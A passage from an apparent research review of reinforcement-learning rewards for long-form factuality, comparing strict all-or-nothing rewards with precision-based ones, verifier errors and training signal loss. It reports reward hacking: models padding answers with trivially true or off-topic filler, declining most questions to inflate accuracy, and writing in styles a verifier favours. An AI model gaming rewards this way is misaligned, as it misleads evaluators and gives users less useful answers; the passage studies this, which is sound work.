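*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that researchers can cheat in this way "intentionally or not". A model can also do so without intending to, because GRPO makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored highly.

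Even uninformative filler can raise the share of claims that are true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive claims easily exceeded 80% precision without conveying substantial knowledge.

Their remedy, also called CORE, selects claims before the verifier sees them. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other, so a repeated fact counts once. Among the remaining combinations, it prefers informative claims, where the informativeness of a claim $c$ is

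$$w(c)=\min_{h}\,\bigl(-\log p(c\mid h)\bigr)$$

Here $h$ ranges over a list of trivial statements about the subject, such as "the person exists" or "the person breathes", and $p(c\mid h)$ is the estimated probability that $c$ is true given $h$. A claim that follows from one of these statements has a weight near 0, and CORE can exclude it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* tests for trivially true sentences more simply, by checking each sentence against the question alone.

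Both tests would probably miss the answer about Leon Wildes, because facts about immigration law are informative, distinct from each other and not implied by the question. Jiang and colleagues allow for this by letting users multiply each weight by a separate judgment of relevance. A developer who wants to stop off-topic filler needs that judgment for every claim, but the Meta reward uses a single judgment for the whole answer.

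### An independent reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality training methods. One is the Meta method, which they call FactGRPO. FLAME and FactAlign train the model on stored answers that an automatic checker has scored for factuality. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning with rewards designed for short questions. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested the five resulting models on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions.

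| Method | Precision, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Supported claims, Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% | 19.9 |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 62.1% | 18.2 |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 59.8% | 18.1 |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 58.2% | 20.8 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% | 17.6 |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 10.1% | 0.1 |

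No method brought a broad improvement. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies only because its answers shrank to about three words. FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies rose significantly, from 0.325 to 0.342, when only relevant claims counted, but the gain was not significant when $K$ was 23 instead of 20. Its precision on biographies was also significantly higher than the untrained model's when Amatya and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia instead of web search results.

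Depending on the method, and leaving out FAITH, 178 to 223 of the 490 long biographies (about two fifths) contained at least one filler claim. The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information, then explained what garden designers do, and scored a smoothed precision of 0.93. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. The average reward in the main FactGRPO run was only about 0.3. The model had trained without the relevance term, but that term is worth at most 0.1 and could hardly account for the difference.

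These results show that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training caused the filler. A relevance filter removed 1.1 of FactGRPO's 10.1 supported claims per biography and 1.4 of the untrained model's 12.0. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed 25% of FactGRPO's supported claims and 20% of the untrained model's. The untrained model therefore padded its answers about as much as FactGRPO did. The filter also overstates the amount of filler, because human annotators confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

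The reproduction is also a weak test of whether the Meta method works. Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number. They updated only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full training, but this run kept the original rate. The average reward rose only slightly, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Because the model hardly learned to earn the reward, its results are weak evidence of how training on that reward changes a model. Each method also had only one training run in the common comparison, except FactGRPO, which had a second run that restored the missing relevance term and gave similar results.

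The findings on the other methods are useful because they show how misleading a share of correct answers can be. The released KnowRL model's accuracy on short questions rose from 1.9% to 4.6% with training, and Amatya and colleagues confirmed a similar gain, from 2.0% to 5.7%. But this accuracy excludes questions the model declines. The trained model declined 93% of the 500 questions, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

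Amatya and colleagues also scored the models' answers with each other's rewards, leaving out FAITH's very short answers. The untrained model's answers scored higher on FLAME's reward than those of the model trained with FLAME. FactGRPO's answers scored highest on its own reward, but only because all the others failed that reward's format check.

### Paying for particular facts

The Meta reward's detail bonus counts supported claims regardless of which facts are missing. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the bonus and the relevance comparison with an all-or-nothing term in place of precision. They measured coverage with a list of key points for each question. Qwen3-4B went from 16.0 to 19.9 factual sentences per answer, but its coverage score fell from 0.459 to 0.418. The all-or-nothing term may have caused some of that drop, but judging by the sentence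 count alone, the answers would have seemed more complete.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, reward particular facts with a method called KLCF. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the starting model, extract the claims and check them against a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist for that question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates how likely any claim is to be true.

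During reinforcement learning, an answer may state $a$ of the checklist items correctly, contradict $b$ and omit $c$. The two checklist rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{a}{a+b+c},\qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The third main term averages the truth estimates for all claims in the answer. The best weights were a quarter for each checklist term and a half for the truth term, alongside smaller terms for format, length and general quality. Filler that isn't on the checklist doesn't raise the first two terms, but it can raise the third.

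Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki, one of their benchmarks, asks for long answers about Wikipedia topics.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Truth estimate only | 69.6% | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
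| KLCF | 61.2% | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |

The truth estimate alone is close to a plain precision reward, with no extra 1 in the denominator. It nearly halved recall on LongWiki, which fits the explanation that smoothing kept the Meta model's answers detailed. But recall on LongFact rose slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633, so an unsmoothed reward doesn't always reduce detail.

The checklist adds less than this table suggests, because a simpler reward achieved much of the same gain. In a second set of experiments, Li and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model and compared KLCF with a reward that combined FActScore and the number of claims. On LongFact, the simpler reward raised F1@64 from 0.507 to 0.685, and KLCF raised it to 0.692. On Factory, the simpler reward did slightly better, with 0.247 against 0.242. On LongFact, a judge preferred KLCF's answers to the starting model's in 79.3% of comparisons,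 and preferred the answers trained with the simpler reward in 70.3%. Unlike in the Meta ablation, rewarding more claims went along with a high win rate.

KLCF's clearer advantage is speed. After about 20 hours of preparation, which developers can reuse, calculating its reward takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. The preparation also determines which facts the checklist can reward. If the starting model never mentioned an important fact in its eight answers, the fact isn't on the list, and the trained model isn't penalized for leaving it out.

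## Why the strict reward loses training signal on long answers

Under the all-or-nothing reward, no amount of filler makes up for a false claim, but this strictness also means long answers rarely earn the reward. If each claim is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims has a $0.9^{30}$, or 4.2%, chance of containing no false claims. This table gives that chance for other accuracies and lengths.

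| Accuracy per claim | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.12% | 2 in 10 billion |
| 90% | 35% | 4.2% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

An answer ten times as long needs roughly a tenth of the error rate to be error-free as often. Ten claims at 90% precision and 100 claims at 99% precision have almost the same chance of all being correct. Real answers are error-free somewhat more often than this if their errors cluster, but precision also tends to fall as answers get longer.

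### Precision falls with length

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Even these small drops in precision matter for an all-or-nothing reward. If a biography makes 15 claims per 100 words, the chance that it has no false claims falls from 43% at 100 words to 0.06% at 500. Most of this fall comes from the larger number of claims. If precision stayed at 94.5%, the 500-word biography would have no false claims 1.4% of the time.

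Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that early errors cause later ones. They put a mistake, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, into the first sentence of a biography and let GPT-4o continue. The rest was 91.2% precise, against 90.8% without the mistake. The second was that the model loses accuracy as the preceding text grows. But a 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% precise whether it followed 100 or 400 words on early life.

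The third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably, fitted best. GPT-4o's precision was 86.0% when it wrote 400 words on early life and 400 on career in separate answers, and 88.3% when it covered both topics in one answer with 200 words on each. The claims a model adds to lengthen an answer are therefore its least reliable, and a model that shortens its answers can gain accuracy by dropping them.

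The decline can be much steeper in small models. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on prompts that each asked for five facts about a topic. Half of the 600 topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth.

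Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four correct answers, the models got the fifth right 57% of the time, probably because a model that has just answered four correctly knows the topic well. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims. The two results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues measured each claim against the average for its own answer, which removes the difference between famous and obscure subjects.

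Early errors do more damage when a model has to compute its answer. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks such as matrix multiplication, where a program can compute every correct entry. They altered what the model had already written and found that errors in that text and greater length each lowered later accuracy, although length had a limited effect. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is more relevant to biographies, which depend on recalled facts.

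### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so if all eight answers to a prompt contain a false claim, the model learns nothing about truth from them. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that only the KL penalty still acts on such a group.

If an answer is clean with probability $c$, a group of $G$ answers contains both clean and flawed ones with probability

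$$1-c^G-(1-c)^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives the following shares of informative groups.

| Accuracy per claim | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 1.0% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 97% | 29% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 98% | 86% | 4.6% |
| 99% | 55% | 91% | 97% |

The strict reward also can't distinguish between answers when every answer in a group is clean. With ten claims per answer, each 99% likely to be correct, this happens in 45% of groups of eight. A precision reward hardly ever produces ties across a whole group. With 30 claims per answer, each 90% likely to be correct, all eight answers would have the same number of errors in only about one group in 55,000.

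Chen, Asai and colleagues used 16 prompts in each training step. With 30 claims per answer and 90% accuracy, four or five of those prompts would be informative. At 80% accuracy, there would be about one informative prompt every six steps.

Measurements from mathematics, where rewards are usually 0 or 1, suggest that uninformative groups are even more common than such averages imply. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four answers while training a model on school mathematics. All four answers received the same reward in 69% of the groups, usually because all four were wrong. The model's initial accuracy was about 25%, which would have produced identical rewards in 32% of groups if every problem had been equally hard. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found identical rewards in 65% to 67% of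 24,998 groups of eight, compared with a prediction of about 10%.

The predictions fail because prompts differ in difficulty. Nie and colleagues prove that, for a given average success rate, such differences can only increase the share of uninformative groups. In one of their measurements, the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%.

Biographies differ in the same way. Suppose a model is 99% accurate on famous people and 81% accurate on obscure ones, with equal numbers of each. Its 30-claim answers are then clean 37% of the time on average. Only 46% of groups are informative, compared with 97% if every subject had that average rate, and nearly all of the informative groups are about famous people. The strict reward therefore gives the model very little training signal on obscure people, where it makes most of its errors.

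When exactly one answer in a group of eight is clean, its advantage is 2.65, while each of the others has −0.38. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the resulting update pushes the model from the average failed answer towards the average successful one, with a strength equal to the standard deviation of the rewards. This strength is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for an even split. The model still learns a good deal from the group, but what it learns depends on a single clean answer, which may have avoided errors through luck or brevity.

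Methods that learn from stored answers have a similar problem. Chen, Asai and colleagues did not use their all-or-nothing reward to build training pairs for DPO. For many prompts, the answers all scored zero or all scored one, so generating the data would have been inefficient.

### Ways to recover the signal

A developer can sample more answers per prompt. With groups of 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, 94% of groups would be informative at 90% accuracy per claim and 30 claims per answer. But at 80% accuracy, a developer would need about 1,860 answers for a 90% chance of getting at least one error-free answer. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with a success rate of one in 10,000, where 98.7% of groups produce no update even with 128 answers each.

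The remedy works well within its limits. Nie and colleagues' model solved 25.5% of test problems before training, 28.4% after training with groups of four, and 81.7% after training with groups of eight.

Another remedy is to discard uninformative groups and sample new prompts until the batch is full. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this. With 30 claims per answer and 90% accuracy, each informative group would require about 27 answers. At 80% accuracy it would require about 800, and the verifier would have to check them all. Resampling also shifts training further towards well-known subjects, because it drops subjects on which every answer contains an error.

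Nie and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a fixed standard instead of the group average. A correct answer always gets an advantage of 1 and a wrong one −1, so when every answer in a group is wrong, training makes all of them less likely. This raised accuracy to 73.8% with groups of four and 85.8% with groups of eight. Discouraging failed attempts in mathematics makes untried solutions more likely, but discouraging a failed biography would also discourage its true claims, without showing the model what to write instead.

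Partial credit avoids the ties. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check claims against documents and to give a verdict, the matching evidence, its reasoning and a diagnosis of any error. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, the model did not improve in 350 steps. When they scored five parts of the output separately, its F1 rose from 64.9 to 69.0.

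Yuan and colleagues blame the failure on groups with nearly uniform rewards and expect the same in any task whose outputs have several required parts. Their figures only partly support this. They put the initial success rate at about 37%, and at that rate 97% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures if all prompts were equally hard. Uneven difficulty may have produced more groups with identical rewards, but the reward also did not measure most of what the model had to learn, and it gave full marks for a verdict that was correct by luck even when the reasoning was poor.

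One objection to partial credit, raised in *CoRPO* (2025), is that GRPO can reinforce a failed answer merely because it is less bad than the rest of its group. If a group of biographies averages 12 false claims, training makes one with nine false claims more likely. This is a serious objection in mathematics, where a wrong result gets no closer to being useful by being less wrong, but going from 12 false claims to nine improves a biography unless the reader needs every claim to be true.

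### The verifier's own errors

A verifier that checks claims one by one has its own multiple-testing problem. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently. It then passes a clean answer, one with only true claims, with probability $0.98^{30}$, or 55%, if the answer has 30 claims. The all-or-nothing reward gives 0 to the other 45% or so, while a precision reward gives clean answers 0.98 on average. With 100 claims, 87% of clean answers score 0 under the all-or-nothing reward. The verifier could wrongly reject at most 0.17% of true claims if it is to fail no more than 5% of clean 30-claim answers, which is almost exactly the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/30.

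These mistakes also make informative groups rarer. At 90% accuracy and 30 claims per answer, the share of groups with at least one rewarded answer falls from 29% to 17%.

Actual verifiers make far more mistakes than this. Zhao and colleagues compared the verdicts of three pipelines with the majority verdict of human annotators on 786 biographical facts. FActScore agreed with the annotators on 70% of the facts, SAFE on 84%, and their own pipeline on 89%. Even the best pipeline would disagree with people on about three claims in a 30-claim answer. FActScore often fails because it checks claims only against the subject's Wikipedia page. It rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page it checked, about the actor Lanny Flaherty, doesn't mention this.

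The audit by Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. The untrained model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0. The audit's percentages suggest that about 11.6 of the accepted claims and 5.5 of the rejected ones were well supported, so VeriScore would reject roughly 32% of all well-supported claims. At that rate, an answer with 30 claims, all well supported, would pass the strict reward about once in 100,000 attempts, while a precision reward would give it 0.68 on average.

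The estimate is uncertain. Amatya and colleagues balanced their sample across verdicts and drew it from six models, so the percentages may not hold for one model's biographies, and the two annotators agreed on only 78% of claims. Wrong rejections probably also cluster in answers about obscure people, for whom a search finds little, so more clean answers would pass than if the errors were independent. But even if the true rate were a tenth of the estimate and the errors were independent, the strict reward would still be 0 for 62% of clean 30-claim answers.

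Other parts of the pipeline add noise. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the two lists of extracted claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers. The choice of evidence matters more. Passages from the subject's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, so an answer that passes with web search could easily fail with Wikipedia.

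Wrongly accepting a claim does much less harm under claim-by-claim checking. By the same estimate, VeriScore accepts about 3.4% of unsupported claims. An answer with three false claims would pass only if the verifier missed all three, which would happen about four times in 100,000. With this verifier, most of the strict reward's errors are therefore good answers that fail.

### What noisy rewards do to learning

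Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether such errors merely slow training or change its outcome. They consider answers that are either good or bad and a verifier that passes a share TPR of the good ones and a share FPR of the bad ones. Everything depends on the difference between the two:

$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

If $b$ is the share of bad answers that the model writes, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO without a KL penalty changes $b$ at the rate

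$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

When $J$ is positive, bad answers eventually disappear, however noisy the verifier is. When $J$ is zero, the model doesn't improve, and when it is negative, bad answers replace good ones. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards, and the outcome changed at $J=0$ as predicted.

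The verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of true claims has a $J$ of about 0.55 for 30-claim answers if no flawed answer passes. In this theory, training with the strict reward would still succeed eventually, but it may take a very long time. Even with a perfect verifier, a model that writes clean answers 4.2% of the time learns at about a fifteenth of the speed of one that writes them half the time. A model that never writes a clean answer never starts learning. The formula also averages over many answers, so it leaves out the further loss of training signal when every answer in a small group fails.

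Gupta and Joshi conclude that random verifier errors mostly slow learning, but that they also lower final accuracy when training stops after a limited number of steps or includes a KL penalty. Real training has a step limit and often a KL penalty.

The effect of verifier noise on the ideal policy in Dymetman's analysis depends on the KL penalty coefficient, $\beta$. A noisy verifier reduces the gap in expected reward between clean and flawed answers from 1 to $J$, so the policy multiplies the odds of a clean answer by $e^{J/\beta}$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$. A $\beta$ of 0.23 would raise the share of clean answers from 10% to 90% with a perfect verifier, but to only 54% with a $J$ of 0.55. At the much smaller $\beta$ of 0.001 used by Chen, Asai and colleagues, the difference would be negligible.

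Fact-checking also produces systematic errors, which Gupta and Joshi distinguish from random ones. Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, and a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. A verifier that relies on web search rejects true claims mainly when the web has little information about them. A model can respond by leaving out poorly documented facts that it knows. Both kinds of reward encourage this, but the strict one encourages it more because a single rejected claim removes the whole reward.

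### One verdict for the whole answer

Binary RAR's contradiction check avoids much of this build-up because it gives one verdict on the whole answer instead of 30 on separate claims. *Only Say What You Know* calls the resulting signal "sparse but robust". The verifier still compares every claim with the evidence, so false alarms may become more common in longer answers, but they need not build up as they do with separate verdicts.

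This leniency probably also explains how training could begin. Before training, Qwen3-8B's biographies had 8.8 true claims out of 30 by the claim-by-claim test. At that accuracy, a reward that required support for every claim would have given all zeros to almost every group of eight answers. The training prompts were not biographies and may have been easier. But since the model learned, the verifier must have passed some answers and failed others in many groups, and a good share of those it passed probably contained errors it couldn't detect.

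The number of informative groups does not reflect the harm from such misses. A whole-answer check that passes 95% of clean answers and 40% of flawed ones has a $J$ of 0.55, the same as the claim-by-claim verifier with 2% wrong rejections. If 4.2% of answers are clean, 99% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures under this check, but fewer than one in ten of the passing answers is clean.

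Rad and colleagues' coding experiments suggest that wrong passes do somewhat more damage than wrong failures. In the results that Gupta and Joshi list, the model scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. With $J$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong failures and 14.6 when most were wrong passes.

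## Experiments that compare strict and partial-credit rewards

Three teams have trained models with an all-or-nothing reward and at least one alternative, and their results conflict. In one comparison, the all-or-nothing reward led to slightly fewer false claims than a fractional reward and reduced answer quality much less. In another, models trained with the two rewards scored almost the same. In the third, the all-or-nothing reward made models leave out much of the requested information.

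### Binary RAR against a VeriScore reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared Binary RAR with four other ways of training Qwen3. Two used reinforcement learning, one with a language model's quality rating as the reward and the other with VeriScore. The other two were supervised fine-tuning on the most precise of eight answers to each prompt, and DPO on pairs of answers that differed widely in precision but by less than 10% in length. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B in percent. In Arena-Hard, as in AlpacaEval, a language model judges the quality of answers.

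| Training | False claims, biographies | False claims, WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 75.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 55.7 | 17.4 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Quality rating | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 53.9 | 17.9 |

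Both factuality rewards worked far better than fine-tuning or DPO. Binary RAR's average lead of 3.1 points over the VeriScore reward comes almost entirely from the biographies. The difference in quality is much larger. The AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points with the VeriScore reward and by 0.8 with Binary RAR. On short questions, Binary RAR also gave fewer wrong answers, 27.6% against 42.3%.

The lead over the VeriScore model on false claims is more impressive than its size suggests, because that model was trained on nearly the same measure that the test uses. Chen and colleagues used the same instructions to extract and check claims for the reward and the test, and both count unsupported claims as errors.

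However, Chen and colleagues stopped training the VeriScore model after 1,000 steps, compared with about 2,000 for Binary RAR, to limit the damage to its general abilities. It still lost 23% on AlpacaEval and 20% on Arena-Hard, exceeding their 10% limit. An earlier checkpoint would probably have preserved more of the model's quality but removed fewer of its false claims.

The VeriScore reward was also a weak example of a fractional reward. Chen and colleagues describe it as the percentage of supported claims and mention no relevance term. In Meta's experiments, adding a relevance term to a precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. The missing relevance term may therefore explain more of the drop on AlpacaEval than partial credit does.

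The VeriScore reward did less harm to the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, lowering its AlpacaEval score by 8%, from 41.7 to 38.4. Binary RAR raised the score to 43.0. The smaller model's KL penalty was three times as heavy as the larger model's, which may have limited the damage. The gap in false claims was wider than for the larger model, with a rate of 37.7% under Binary RAR and 46.9% under the VeriScore reward.

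### Three rewards in between

Chen and colleagues also trained models with three variants that lie between the two rewards. They plot the results without giving exact numbers and conclude that Binary RAR is better than all three.

The first variant turns VeriScore into a reward of 0 or 1, with a threshold at 50% precision. Answer quality still declined, so a two-valued reward does not protect quality by itself. But this variant is far from strict, because an answer with 16 true claims and 14 false ones earns the full reward. A model can also bring an answer with 14 true claims and 16 false ones past the threshold by adding three safe generalities.

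The second variant defines errors as Binary RAR does but gives partial credit, rewarding the share of claims that the evidence does not contradict. The model trained with it learned to make true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. This comparison is the closest any of the three teams came to testing strictness alone, and it favours the strict reward. However, the two rewards also differ in how they check answers, since the variant checks each claim separately and Binary RAR gives a single verdict on the whole answer.

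In the third variant, the same verifier rates the whole answer from 0 to 10. The model learned to write in styles the verifier rated higher. This result provides little evidence about partial credit, because the rating is nearly as strict as Binary RAR. The verifier is instructed to give a 3 or 4 to an answer with one clear contradiction, whatever its length. A biography with one false claim in 30 would get at most 4 out of 10, even though its precision would be 0.97.

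GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why a finer scale caused trouble. Suppose all eight answers in a group are clean, and the verifier gives seven of them a 9 and the eighth a 10 because of its style. The eighth answer then has an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single clean answer among seven flawed ones under Binary RAR. When all eight answers are clean, Binary RAR gives them equal rewards, so such differences in style have no effect. VeriScore precision has the same weakness as the rating, because small differences in how the pipeline extracts or checks claims can become large advantages. The Meta team avoided this by not dividing by the standard deviation.

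### The same two rewards on five models

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo et al.) trained five models with Binary RAR and with a VeriScore reward. This VeriScore reward includes the detail and relevance terms that the first comparison lacked. The table gives the average F1@K, in percent, on five sets of questions that call for long factual answers.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
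|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 | 59.47 | 60.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two rewards' scores never differ by more than 0.7 points, and Binary RAR scores higher on three of the five models. Both do worse than the paper's own method, which teaches a model to label the reliability of its reasoning steps and scores 69.11 on Qwen3-8B.

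In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, neither reward had much effect on the two smaller Qwen models. The precision of Qwen3-8B's biographies was 30.7% before training, 29.7% after training with the VeriScore reward and 29.6% after training with Binary RAR. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Binary RAR raised the precision of the same model's biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%. Luo and colleagues did not reproduce that improvement, so we can't conclude much from their tie about which reward improves factuality more. They don't report the KL weight or the number of training steps for either reward, so it's hard to tell why their results differ.

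The Llama models did improve, but by producing more claims. With Binary RAR, Llama-3.1-8B's average recall rose from 67.7% to 81.0%, while its precision slipped from 62.9% to 62.6%. The VeriScore reward led to similar recall (80.6%) and precision (63.0%). Binary RAR does not reward additional claims, so it is unlikely to have caused the 13-point rise in recall.

A more plausible cause is an earlier stage of training. Llama models don't reason before they answer, so Luo and colleagues first fine-tuned them to do so. If the scores in the first column belong to the original Llama models, that stage could account for most of the gain under both rewards. Amatya and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with five other methods. After the supervised stage, the final training step changed precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points.

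The two rewards differed as theory predicts in one case, Qwen3-8B on Factory-Hard. Its precision was 67.6% with Binary RAR and 56.9% with the VeriScore reward, while its recall was 73.1% and 84.3%, respectively. This could be due to chance, because the other four models' precision on that benchmark differed by less than 1.5 points between the two rewards.

F1@K would also miss the kind of harm that Chen and colleagues saw, because it gives a true general statement the same credit as a true specific fact. A judge that reads whole answers can mark down a vague or padded one. On AlpacaFact, one of the five benchmarks, which takes its 253 questions from AlpacaEval's instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 74.1 with the VeriScore reward and 73.8 with Binary RAR.

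### When the test measures coverage

Wang and colleagues varied the reward while keeping the prompts, judge model and other training settings the same. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document to answer from, and half were open questions from WildChat.

The strictest reward is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The other rewards either combine this term with others or replace it.

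They measured coverage with a checklist for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a list of key points, some required and some optional, and a third model merged the two lists into one of at most 25 points. If an answer covers $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points, its coverage is

$$C=0.8\,\frac{r_c}{r_t}$$

Once it covers all the required points, the optional ones can raise the score from 0.8 to 1.

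Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on 256 questions from each of four sets. FACTS Grounding includes a document with each question, and LongFact consists of open questions. In the other two sets, the model writes biographies, either with the person's Wikipedia article (open-book) or from memory (closed-book). They also tested two kinds of task unlike the training prompts. CL-bench tasks depend on information in the prompt and are scored with checklists. For a set of creative-writing prompts, a judge compares each text with one from a fixed model.

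These are the results for Qwen3-4B. The fourth column leaves out the closed-book biographies and is calculated from the paper's appendix.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Coverage without closed-book | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.483 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| All-grounded | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.433 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
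| All-grounded, detail, relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.545 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| All-grounded, checklist | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.628 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| All-grounded, checklist, relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.653 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.712 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

The all-grounded reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, from 0.214 to 0.412, but coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.334. It also lowered scores on CL-bench and creative writing, neither of which mainly tests factual accuracy.

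About 70% of the coverage loss comes from the closed-book biographies, and strictness probably did not cause that part. Coverage on them fell from 0.39 before training to between 0.03 and 0.05 after training with any of the five rewards, including the one based only on coverage. With these biographies excluded, coverage under the all-grounded reward fell from 0.483 to 0.433. This smaller loss appears only in Gemini's verdicts, where coverage fell from 0.579 to 0.476. In GPT-OSS's verdicts, it stayed at about 0.39.

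The reward with detail and relevance terms seems to reduce coverage across the four sets combined, but without the closed-book biographies, coverage rose from 0.483 to 0.545.

The clearest evidence that strict rewards reduce coverage comes from FACTS Grounding, where coverage fell according to both judges. After training with the strict reward, Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers rose from 0.44 to 0.81, but the number of factual sentences fell from 9.5 to 4.6 and coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43.

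The DeepSeek model lost more. Its results for the all-grounded reward and for the version with detail and relevance terms seem to be swapped between the paper's main table and its appendix, but the two rewards had similar effects:

| Measure | Before training | After training with these two rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported answers | 0.206 | 0.496 and 0.512 |
| Coverage | 0.364 | 0.223 and 0.163 |
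| Factual sentences | 19.4 | 8.9 and 8.6 |
| CL-bench | 0.064 | 0.025 and 0.017 |
| Creative writing | 0.046 | 0.024 and 0.016 |

The closed-book biographies don't explain this loss, because coverage still fell without them, from 0.47 to 0.29 with one reward and to 0.21 with the other. In early runs with the all-grounded reward, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank within a few steps, so Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, but coverage still collapsed.

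### Adding a checklist to the reward

The checklist rewards recovered the missing content. One gives equal weight to the all-grounded term $G$, which is 0 or 1, and to coverage:

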